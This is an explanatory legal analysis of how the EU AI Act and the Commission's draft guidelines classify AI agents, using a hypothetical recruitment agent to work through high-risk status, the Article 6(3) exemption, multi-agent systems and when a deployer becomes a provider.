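# Transparency and bias duties for AI agents in high-stakes sectors under the EU AI Act

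## What is the EU AI Act, and does it cover AI agents?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Its design resembles that of the EU's product safety laws. Companies that sell or use an AI system must meet requirements that become stricter the more harm the system could do, and public authorities can order them to correct the system or take it off the market. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that supply AI systems there or whose systems produce output used there, under Article 2 as it appears in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

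An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by breaking it into smaller tasks, choosing and using a tool for each, and deciding what to do next based on the results. A tool call is a request to outside software, for example to run a search, query a database or send an email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

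Suppose a software firm sells a recruitment agent that runs on another company's language model, which the firm pays to access. An employer subscribes and enters a vacancy. The agent then finds candidates, reads and ranks CVs, writes to applicants and books interviews. The Act has no chapter for such products, so the employer and the software firm have to work out their duties from its general categories.

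### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that Article 5 prohibits, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

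Most of the Act's requirements concern the next category, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs as an example from employment. The recruitment agent is therefore likely to be high-risk, although some Annex III systems are exempt.

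Below these are systems with disclosure duties under Article 50, including those that talk to people and those that generate text, images, audio or video. Everything else falls into a residual class for which the Act has almost no rules. One exception is Article 4, under which every provider and deployer, whatever the level of risk, should take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

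The Commission draws the four risk levels as a pyramid, which can mislead because a system may belong to two levels at once. For example, an agent that ranks applicants and also writes to them can be both high-risk and subject to disclosure duties.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, fall outside the Act's risk pyramid. They include the large language models behind OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and Chapter V of the Act puts separate duties on the companies that supply them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for systems depend on their risk, while those for models depend on their capability.

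### Does an agent meet the definition of an AI system?

The rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that definition into seven elements, and we will check the recruitment agent against each one.

An AI system must be *machine-based*, which means that it runs on hardware and software. No agent fails this.

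It must also operate with some *autonomy*, which excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets this requirement if it generates the output by itself. So making a recruiter approve each email before an agent sends it does not take the agent outside the Act.

*Adaptiveness*, the ability to keep learning during use, is optional because Article 3(1) says only that a system "may" have it. An agent whose underlying model never changes after release can therefore still be an AI system.

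The system must pursue *objectives*, which can be explicit or implicit. "Give me five candidates for this post by Friday" is an explicit one. The European Commission distinguishes objectives from the intended purpose. Objectives are internal to the system and can change with every task. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The recruitment agent's intended purpose is recruitment, whatever a user asks it to do.

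The next element, *inference*, does the most to distinguish AI systems from ordinary software. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, using techniques such as machine learning or reasoning over encoded knowledge. Software that only follows rules written by people does not qualify. A script that discards every CV without a driving licence and offers the remaining applicants the next free slot is ordinary automation, even if its seller calls it an agent. The recruitment agent meets the requirement because it uses a language model trained on data to determine how to read a CV and which step to take next.

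Its *outputs* must be things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The recruitment agent can produce all four: an estimate of how well someone fits the job, an email, a shortlist and a booked interview. The Commission uses recruitment to explain the difference between a recommendation and a decision. A suggested candidate is a recommendation if people then evaluate the candidate, but a decision if the system applies its suggestion automatically. The same ranking can therefore be either, depending on what the agent does with it next.

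Finally, the outputs must be able to *influence* a physical or virtual environment. The Commission counts data flows and software ecosystems as virtual environments, so adding a calendar entry or sending an applicant a message is enough. Nannini and colleagues see this as the element that captures what agents add to models that only produce text, and they conclude that an agent meets the whole definition.

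### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission reached much the same conclusion in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated page on its help site. It says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. The rules for both therefore apply. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as a model with "systemic risk", whose suppliers have extra duties.

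They hedge in one place, saying that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface. The hedge comes from recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the head of the Act. Under that recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

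Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition might not cover the actions agents take autonomously. The worry looks weak as a reading of Article 3(1). An agent that can send an email has at least one component besides its model, the connection to a mail server. The definition's list of outputs is also open-ended, so an action need not fit one of the four types it names. The worry is stronger when applied to the duties that follow from the definition, since a rule that suits a single score or answer may be a poor fit for a chain of thirty tool calls.

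Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, gave a slightly different account, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*. She described agents as covered "mainly" because they have elements of general-purpose AI systems. These systems are built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. That description fits a general office assistant better than an agent sold only for recruitment.

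The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". At a meeting on 16 November 2026, its AI Office, which helps to supervise the Act, wanted outside advice on subjects including agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in Annex XIV, a list of codes for the bodies that carry out outside checks on AI systems, and without defining it. The basic coverage of agents is not in doubt, because it rests on the text of the Act, which the Commission cannot change by revising its published views. But the Commission may change its view of how particular duties apply to a system that acts in many steps.

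### Provider, deployer and affected person

Most duties in the Act fall on either the *provider* or the *deployer* of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. For the recruitment agent, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such an agent for its own use would be both.

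An *affected person* is someone about whom others use the system's output. Article 2 includes affected persons in the Union in the Act's scope, but Article 3 does not define the term. Here they are the applicants and the people the agent found online but passed over. Those passed over may never learn that anyone considered them.

The company that trained the language model is also a provider, but of the model rather than the agent. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the agent as two distinct regulatory objects. The model company has duties under Chapter V for the general-purpose model, while the software firm and the employer have duties under Chapter III for the agent if it is high-risk. It makes no difference that the software firm only accesses the model over the internet, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 100* applies however the supplier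 brings the model to market.

The Act regulates both layers because neither company sees the whole system. The model company does not know that someone will use its model to rank warehouse staff in Lyon, and the software firm did not choose the training data. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models, model companies must give the firms that build on their models a good enough understanding of them for those firms to meet their own obligations. Even when the model company has met every requirement in Chapter V, the software firm must still show that the recruitment agent as a whole, including its tools and instructions, complies. Roles can also shift, for instance when an employer uses a general assistant for hiring.

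### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The main reasons given in its recitals are that the technical standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both dates.

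The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules would apply once it decided that enough support was available, or on a fixed latest date if it had not decided by then, according to a document from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The final law has only fixed dates. The Council approved the amendments in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

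| Date | What starts to apply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions | Applies |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models | Applies |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties under Article 50 | Applies |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the ninth prohibition | Applies |
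| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment | Still to come |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Still to come |

The recruitment agent is therefore already subject to the prohibitions and the disclosure duties, while the heavier requirements for high-risk systems are a year away. Fixed dates let the software firm plan ahead, but they also mean that those requirements will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. By October 2026 only one standard had been published, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

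### Which texts bind

The AI Act is binding law in every member state without needing national legislation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with final authority.

Commission guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on the definition, and a court can disagree with them. They still matter in practice because Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when they put their penalty rules into effect. A company that ignores them should be prepared to justify doing so.

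Codes of practice are voluntary. Companies can use them to help show that they meet certain duties, such as those for general-purpose models or for marking AI-generated content. But the EU's legislators describe the codes' legal effect as limited, and following a code does not create a presumption that a company complies.

Harmonised standards are voluntary technical documents from the European standards bodies. Once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a standard's reference, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that takes another route must show for itself that its system complies.

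DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists guidelines on the Article 50 disclosure duties from 20 July 2026, but it lists the guidelines on which systems are high-risk only as a draft of 19 May 2026. The Commission had apparently still not adopted that draft by early December, so the software firm can rely on the binding text of Article 6 and Annex III, but the Commission's interpretation of that text is only provisional.

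## When is an agent high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the AI Act. Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, and Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The recruitment agent comes under Annex III, as do most agents that deal with job applicants, borrowers or people claiming benefits.

Providers must classify their own systems before putting them on the market. A software firm that advertises its agent for screening applicants cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding recruitment in its terms of service, because its sales material also helps define the agent's intended purpose. Agents sold for no particular purpose also raise the question of who is responsible for them.

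The fullest explanation of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The final version apparently has not been published yet. The Commission extended the comment period to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. National authorities will probably follow the guidelines even though they are not binding, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

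### Agents in regulated products

Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission accepts that a software update or a remote service can qualify as a safety component, so an agent running on a distant server could be one for a lift.

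The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under its recital 7, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only assist users, optimise performance, automate work or add convenience have no safety function, even inside a regulated product.

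The draft counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglect could injure people. An agent that manages the lifts in an office block therefore has a safety function if its provider intends it to spot worn brakes and call an engineer, but not if it only groups passengers who are going to the same floor.

The draft's second test concerns what happens when the AI fails. In its example, a system makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the system would still be a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The Commission based this test on the old definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus has since replaced, and recital 7 does not discuss failure. The final guidelines will need to apply the new definition. Until then, a provider should not rely on the gas example to decide whether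 its system is a safety component.

Recital 20 preserves a manufacturer's choice to use a procedure based on harmonised standards where product law allows it, so Article 6(1) does not always require assessment by an outside body. A new Article 6(1a), which is part of the narrowing of the scope of "safety component", takes effect on 2 August 2028 with the other rules for AI in products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

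### The uses listed in Annex III

To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must be intended for one of the specific uses listed under the annex's eight areas. Operating in one of those areas is not enough. The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission can add to it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The table gives some of the Commission's draft examples for the areas where agents are most likely to be used.

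| Area | High-risk | Outside the listed use | Within the use, but exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Searching job boards and social media to produce a shortlist; scoring applicants' answers | Helping a jobseeker to tailor a CV; advertising the employer's brand | Checking a lawyer's bar membership in an official register; scheduling interviews |
| Worker management | Assigning shifts by punctuality and ratings; suspending tutors with low scores | Booking desks; planning business trips | Compiling attendance records into monthly reports |
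| Public benefits | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit; flagging claims for fraud checks | Sending a claim to the right office | Translating applications; summarising medical reports |
| Creditworthiness | Scoring people for consumer loans or mortgages | Helping people to complete an application; valuing collateral | No example |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk; setting premiums | Handling claims; designing products | No example |
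| Emergency calls | Sorting calls by urgency; sending out responders | Transcribing calls; booking medical appointments | Showing a commander where casualties are |
| Education | Marking work that counts towards a final grade; monitoring exams | Answering questions about admission rules; checking homework for plagiarism | Averaging marks; sorting applications by level |

The Commission interprets recruitment broadly, as starting when an employer identifies possible candidates, before anyone has applied, and lasting until the employer and the worker sign a contract. A system "evaluates" candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by drawing up a shortlist, even if a person makes the final choice. The recruitment agent's two main functions, finding candidates and ranking CVs, are therefore high-risk uses.

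Whether an agent is high-risk also depends on whom it serves. An agent that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside Annex III if only the jobseeker sees the results, while an employment agency's system that matches the same people to the same jobs is high-risk, even if the calculation is identical. The Commission reasons that the jobseeker's tool works outside the employer's control and the selection process.

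For people already in work, Annex III covers decisions about pay, hours, promotion and dismissal. It also covers performance monitoring and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. When a manager formally makes a decision but relies very heavily on the system, the Commission treats the system as making it. An agent that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs is covered because it allocates work based on behaviour, but one that assigns deliveries by location or by who has a forklift permit is not.

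In public benefits, a small difference in what an assistant does may determine whether it is high-risk. In the draft's examples, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt because it supplies a fact, while one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. An agent that did both would be high-risk, because a system needs only one intended purpose that is on the list and outside the exemption to qualify.

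The credit rules cover systems that score individuals, except those whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. Loan pricing alone is not a listed use, but a system that assesses the borrower and sets the price in one process is high-risk. The Commission would also exclude assessments for premium credit cards and travel loans, because it does not regard these as essential services. Lenders should be cautious about relying on this exclusion, because the limit to essential services appears in the heading of point 5 and in recital 58, but not in point 5(b) itself.

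The Act makes no exception for fraud detection in life and health insurance, so an agent that assesses applicants' risk is still high-risk even if it also looks for fraud. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list.

In education, the Commission distinguishes between feedback that helps students learn and assessment that counts toward their results. A tutoring agent that only corrects exercises is outside Annex III. If teachers also use its reports to set end-of-year grades, and its provider intends them to, it is high-risk.

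### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can treat a system with an Annex III use as not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). This exemption does not cover AI in regulated products. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Agents usually perform several sub-tasks to reach a result, so we consider each condition for four common ones: sorting files, searching, summarising and ranking.

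Condition (a) covers a *narrow procedural task*, and sorting files usually qualifies. Recital 53 lists turning unstructured data into structured data, classifying documents and finding duplicates as examples, and the draft adds sorting school applications by the grade applied for. An agent that files CVs by vacancy does the same kind of work. If it files them as "useful" and "less useful", it makes a value judgement and no longer meets the condition. Ranking fails the condition for the same reason.

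Condition (b) covers AI that improves the result of a completed human activity. The AI may refine that result but not change its substance. An agent could correct the language of a manager's finished promotion report or summarise it for a file. It could not reorder a recruiter's shortlist, because that would produce a different result.

One of the draft's examples seems to break this rule. An online exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm it. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with misconduct. The Commission exempts the system under condition (b). But a suspicion is hardly a completed result, and evaluating the student's behaviour looks like profiling.

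Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them. The system may compare finished human decisions with earlier ones and flag discrepancies, but it must not replace or influence a decision without proper human review. A system that sorts or searches old hiring files to find inconsistent decisions could qualify, but one that ranks current applicants by what past recruiters preferred could not, because it would derive criteria from old decisions and apply them to new people.

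Condition (d) covers *preparatory tasks*, which include indexing and searching under recital 53. Whether a search is preparatory depends largely on what the agent looks for. Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim is preparatory because it gives the case handler general information. Finding people who match a vacancy produces a list of candidates, and the Commission refuses that system the exemption altogether. Organising CVs in a database that recruiters then search is acceptable, however.

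Summarising is harder to classify. Under conditions (a) and (d), the Commission exempts a system that only summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By the same reasoning, an agent that only summarises CVs could be exempt if the recruiter also reads them. It would not be exempt if it ended a summary with "strong fit for this post", because that evaluates the candidate.

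A provider that uses the exemption avoids the high-risk duties, and so do its deployers. But the provider must record its reasoning before release and register the system in a public EU database. The record should explain the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition for exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The Omnibus still requires registration, but with less information. An employer can therefore check whether the seller of a supposedly exempt hiring tool has registered it.

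### Why profiling removes the exemption

A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when its task is narrow or preparatory. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

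The exemption is for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision. Systems that profile people fall outside it because profiling is a judgement about the person the decision concerns.

Processing personal data does not by itself count as profiling. The European Commission says that grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. Copying an applicant's degrees from a CV into a table is therefore probably not profiling, but it is profiling to use those degrees to estimate how well the applicant would do the job. The recruitment agent's ranking function makes this kind of estimate, so the software firm cannot use Article 6(3) for it, however the firm describes the task.

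A system can lose the exemption by profiling someone other than the applicant. In another of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from an employer's usual hiring decisions, which could meet condition (c), but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. It would keep the exemption if it worked only on anonymised past decisions.

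Agents create a difficulty that the draft does not discuss. The exemption in Article 6(3) depends on whether a system *performs* profiling, whereas the Commission tells providers to ask whether they *intend* the system to evaluate people. For most software the answers will be the same, but they may differ for an agent because it chooses some of its own steps. If a recruiter tells a scheduling agent to "book the suitable applicants first", the agent may start judging suitability even though its provider built it only to manage calendars. On the wording of the Act, the provider could then lose the exemption because of something it never intended. It is safer to design the agent so that it cannot open CVs.

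### Why human approval is not enough

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission says that an agent can fall under Annex III even if it only makes suggestions and a person decides. Classification depends on the intended purpose, and a system for selecting applicants has the same purpose whether or not a person approves its selection.

Human oversight should not exempt a system from being high-risk, because Article 14 requires that oversight for high-risk systems. If it did, any provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer have to meet the other high-risk requirements or Article 14 itself.

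Under paragraph 71, human involvement can matter to the exemption, but only as evidence that the AI's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. For example, a case handler who reads the medical reports as well as the summary still has most of the assessment to do.

By contrast, a recruiter who approves the agent's shortlist sees only the applicants it selected. If 400 people apply and the agent proposes five, the recruiter can reject any of the five, but the agent's ranking is in effect the decision for the other 395. The Commission similarly says that a background-check system still influences the outcome if an employer formally requires human review but excludes applicants the system marks as "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

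### When several agents count as one system

Developers often build an agent from several smaller ones, each with its own instructions and tools. In paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats such a combination as a single AI system if its combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would be exempt on its own then becomes part of a high-risk system.

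Without this rule, a firm could easily avoid the Act by replacing its ranking model with several agents. One could extract job titles, another could count years of experience, and a third could compare the totals with the vacancy. The firm could call each of these a narrow procedural task, even though together the agents would still rank the applicants.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The Commission places a component outside the high-risk category altogether if it is separable, is put into service independently and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The provider of such a component would not even have to register it.

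Paragraph 90 is less carefully worded. Consistent with paragraph 75, it denies the exemption to a system that is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence a decision. But it also denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude every component of a multi-agent product, even one that only removes duplicate files, and paragraph 76 would have no effect for agents.

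The literal reading of paragraph 90 is probably wrong. The paragraph cites paragraph 72, which is about something else. The Commission almost certainly meant paragraph 75, under which linked agents count as one system only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. The literal reading also has a weak basis in the Act. Article 6(3) excludes systems that profile people from its exemption from high-risk status, but it does not exclude systems because they are interconnected. The Commission can change the conditions for that exemption by delegated act, but not through guidelines.

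Paragraph 75 is better grounded, because it interprets the term "an AI system" and then applies Article 6(3) to the whole system. The final guidelines could remove the conflict by limiting paragraph 90 to linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. Until they do, a cautious provider should assume that an authority might start from the wider reading.

### Splitting the recruitment agent

Suppose the software firm splits the recruitment agent into four sub-agents, one each to find candidates, rank CVs, write to applicants and book interviews. The sub-agent that finds candidates is high-risk by itself because it selects the people the employer will consider. The sub-agent that ranks CVs, and also profiles applicants, is high-risk by itself too.

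The writing agent would be exempt if it only acknowledged applications, even if its messages included the applicant's name and pronouns. The European Commission gives this as an example. The case for exemption would be weaker if the agent asked applicants about their experience and passed the answers to the ranking agent, because it would then be collecting evidence for the evaluation.

The argument for treating a sub-agent as a separate system is strongest for the scheduler. The Commission exempts a system that compares calendars, offers interview times, sends reminders and arranges things such as sign language interpretation. In the software firm's product, however, the scheduler starts when the ranking agent sends it a shortlist, and the firm sells all four sub-agents together as a way to fill vacancies. An authority would therefore probably treat all four as one high-risk system.

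Several changes would make the scheduler separable. The firm could offer it as a separate product with its own instructions, so that an employer could use it with a shortlist written by hand by a recruiter. It would receive names, contact details and available times, but no scores or CVs, and would offer times according to availability.

The scheduler would also have to send nothing back to the ranking agent that could affect the evaluation. How quickly an applicant replies, or how often they reschedule, could easily become a measure of reliability. A request for a sign language interpreter could reveal a disability. If the ranking agent received this information, the scheduler would be contributing to the assessment of applicants, and there would be no case for treating it separately.

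Finally, the scheduler must not be able to reject anyone. If the employer wants to interview eight people but has only five free slots, a scheduler that offers the slots in order of rank completes the selection that the ranking agent began. The same is true if it closes an application after three unanswered emails. A separable scheduler would report the problem to a recruiter and wait.

Running the scheduler on a different server or renaming it would change none of this. Even if the separation succeeded, the firm would probably still have to document and register the scheduler, because the Commission counts interview scheduling as a recruitment use, though an exempt one.

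### What does "materially influence" mean?

Much of this depends on whether a component materially influences a decision, but the draft sets no threshold for material influence. Under recital 53, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making. Taken literally, this test is very strict. A summary that leaves out an applicant's only relevant qualification can change who gets the job, yet the European Commission is willing to exempt summaries.

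The draft describes the required influence inconsistently, as "appreciable" in some places and "meaningful" or "decisive" in others. A search tool that shows the newest CVs first has an appreciable influence if recruiters stop reading after the first page, but few people would call that influence decisive.

It is also unclear whether material influence is a separate test. The Commission says in paragraph 88 that a system which meets one of the four conditions needs no further assessment of its risk, but also that the conditions must be interpreted in light of the rule against material influence. A provider therefore cannot safely rely on its agent's task being narrow, and also has to assess how the task affects the decision.

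An assistant that detects keywords suggesting a medical emergency during emergency calls is high-risk, because it helps to classify the call. A transcription tool that picks out relevant keywords for the call-taker is outside Annex III, because it does not evaluate the call. But choosing which words are relevant involves some evaluation, and a call-taker might respond to both tools in the same way.

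A provider could measure a component's influence by giving recruiters the same applications with and without it and comparing who reaches the interview stage. The Commission does not ask for such a test, and the result would not show how large a difference must be to count as "material". Still, if removing the component changed a fifth of the shortlist, it would be hard to call the component's task merely procedural.

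### Where does a system end?

Paragraph 75 is easiest to apply when one firm builds all the agents. It is harder to apply when an agent calls another company's agent, for example to test an applicant's coding skills or check a reference. In its chapter on credit and insurance, the European Commission says that authorities and providers must decide case by case whether there is one system or two. They should consider the components, objectives, inputs and outputs, and interfaces with other systems.

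One AI system can supply output to another without becoming part of it. For example, a bank may use one system to calculate how much capital it must hold and a second that uses the first one's output to score borrowers. The Commission classifies only the scoring system as high-risk. This is in some tension with paragraph 75, since the capital system's output also influences decisions about borrowers. The best explanation is that the capital system has its own purpose, whereas the sub-agents in a recruitment product share one.

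That distinction settles some cases involving more than one company. A skills-testing agent sold to employers is high-risk in its own right because its intended purpose is to evaluate candidates. The draft likewise treats a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk, even though other companies use the scores and make the lending decisions. A general translation service does not become high-risk when a recruitment agent sends it a cover letter, because it has a separate purpose.

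A general-purpose outside agent is difficult to classify when it does work specific to recruitment. Suppose the recruitment agent finds a research agent in an online directory and asks it which of two applicants has the stronger publication record. If the research agent's provider has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment uses, that agent is probably not high-risk by itself, even though its answer may decide who gets an interview.

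Paragraph 75 applies to components "configured" for a high-risk use, but nobody configured this combination in advance, because the recruitment agent selected the research agent while running. The draft does not specify whether the research agent becomes part of the recruitment system for that one request, or who would be the provider of the combination. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may clarify who the provider would be.

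The software firm cannot use this gap to avoid the high-risk rules, since its own agent is high-risk anyway. It is unclear how much the firm must include when it assesses that agent. The firm would be prudent to limit the agent to a fixed list of outside services and to include in its assessment any service that helps evaluate applicants.

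## Who is responsible when a general-purpose agent is put to a high-risk use?

The recruitment agent is easy to classify because its maker sells it for recruitment. Many employers will instead have a general office agent that reads files, searches the web, writes documents and sends email. Suppose someone in HR gives it a folder of 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. The applicants face much the same risk as if the employer had bought a hiring tool, but it is less clear who must make sure the ranking meets the AI Act's requirements.

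Responsibility is hard to assign partly because of timing. An AI system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the *provider* intends, and the provider must describe that use before release. The user of a general-purpose agent supplies the task after release, and the agent chooses its tools while running. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by stating some other purpose for its agent, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use it.

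### What a provider intends when it sets no limits

The European Commission gives a provisional answer in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, based on how the provider presents the system across its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. For example, an office agent advertised as "an assistant for any task" can read CVs, and an employer could foreseeably ask it to rank them, so it would be high-risk even if its provider had never mentioned hiring.

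The provider can avoid this by excluding hiring as a use, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the product's overall presentation or examples promote that use. The Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. For example, a ban on recruitment in the terms would not hold if the home page offered a template called "Shortlist candidates in minutes".

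Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft, but their summary of it is slightly stricter than the text. They read it as saying that a disclaimer fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft, a disclaimer fails if the rest of the provider's presentation contradicts it, and foreseeability counts against a provider that has set no consistent limits. The difference matters because almost any capable agent can rank CVs. If capability alone invalidated a disclaimer, no provider of a general office agent could keep the agent out of the high-risk category, however the disclaimer was worded.

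Paragraph 12 seems a sound reading of the Act. A company that sells an agent for any task has arguably specified hiring, since "any" includes it. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid the high-risk rules by keeping their marketing vague. But Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information, and a provider doesn't normally specify a use by not mentioning it. Under paragraph 12, a vague description of an agent's purpose would itself expose a company to the high-risk rules. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to define the purpose early because a vague or overly broad definition can make them underestimate their exposure.

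However, the same office agent can also mark exams, assess benefit claims and score borrowers, so a maker that set no limits might have to meet the high-risk requirements for all of these uses. Few companies would attempt that for an agent that mostly writes meeting notes. Most will probably exclude the uses listed in Annex III, and responsibility will then move to whoever ignores the exclusion.

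### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Because such misuse is outside the intended purpose, it does not make a system high-risk, as the Commission points out in paragraph 10. But if a system is high-risk for another reason, Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of misuse. For example, the software firm that sells the recruitment agent might have to consider that a manager could use it to choose whom to dismiss.

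An employer's request for an office agent to rank CVs is equally foreseeable whether or not the agent's maker has ruled it out. The request falls within the agent's intended purpose if the maker has set no limits, but it is misuse if the maker has consistently excluded hiring.

A maker that excludes hiring from its agent's permitted uses keeps the agent out of the high-risk category. Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, so the maker has no duty under it to consider what happens when employers use the agent to rank applicants anyway. The Act addresses this gap by placing duties on the party that ignored the exclusion.

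### How a user becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties in three situations.

A company can become responsible for a high-risk system already on the market by putting its own name or trademark on it. An employer that presents a software firm's recruitment agent to applicants as its own branded careers assistant could fall under this rule. The employer and the software firm can allocate the duties differently in their contract.

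Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Entering the criteria for a vacancy in the form provided for them would not qualify. Connecting the recruitment agent to a new tool that scores applicants' social media posts probably would.

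Article 25(1)(c) is the most important rule for general-purpose agents. Under it, a person becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they modify the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk" so that it becomes high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. For example, an employer would become the provider if it used an office agent for hiring when the agent's maker had excluded that use.

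*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) concludes that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as modifying its intended purpose. That is probably right, because Article 25(1)(c) would otherwise rarely apply to the general-purpose systems it mentions. But the wording fits this reading poorly, because the intended purpose is by definition the provider's, as set out in documents that an employer cannot edit. It is hard to see how an employer could modify it by typing a request.

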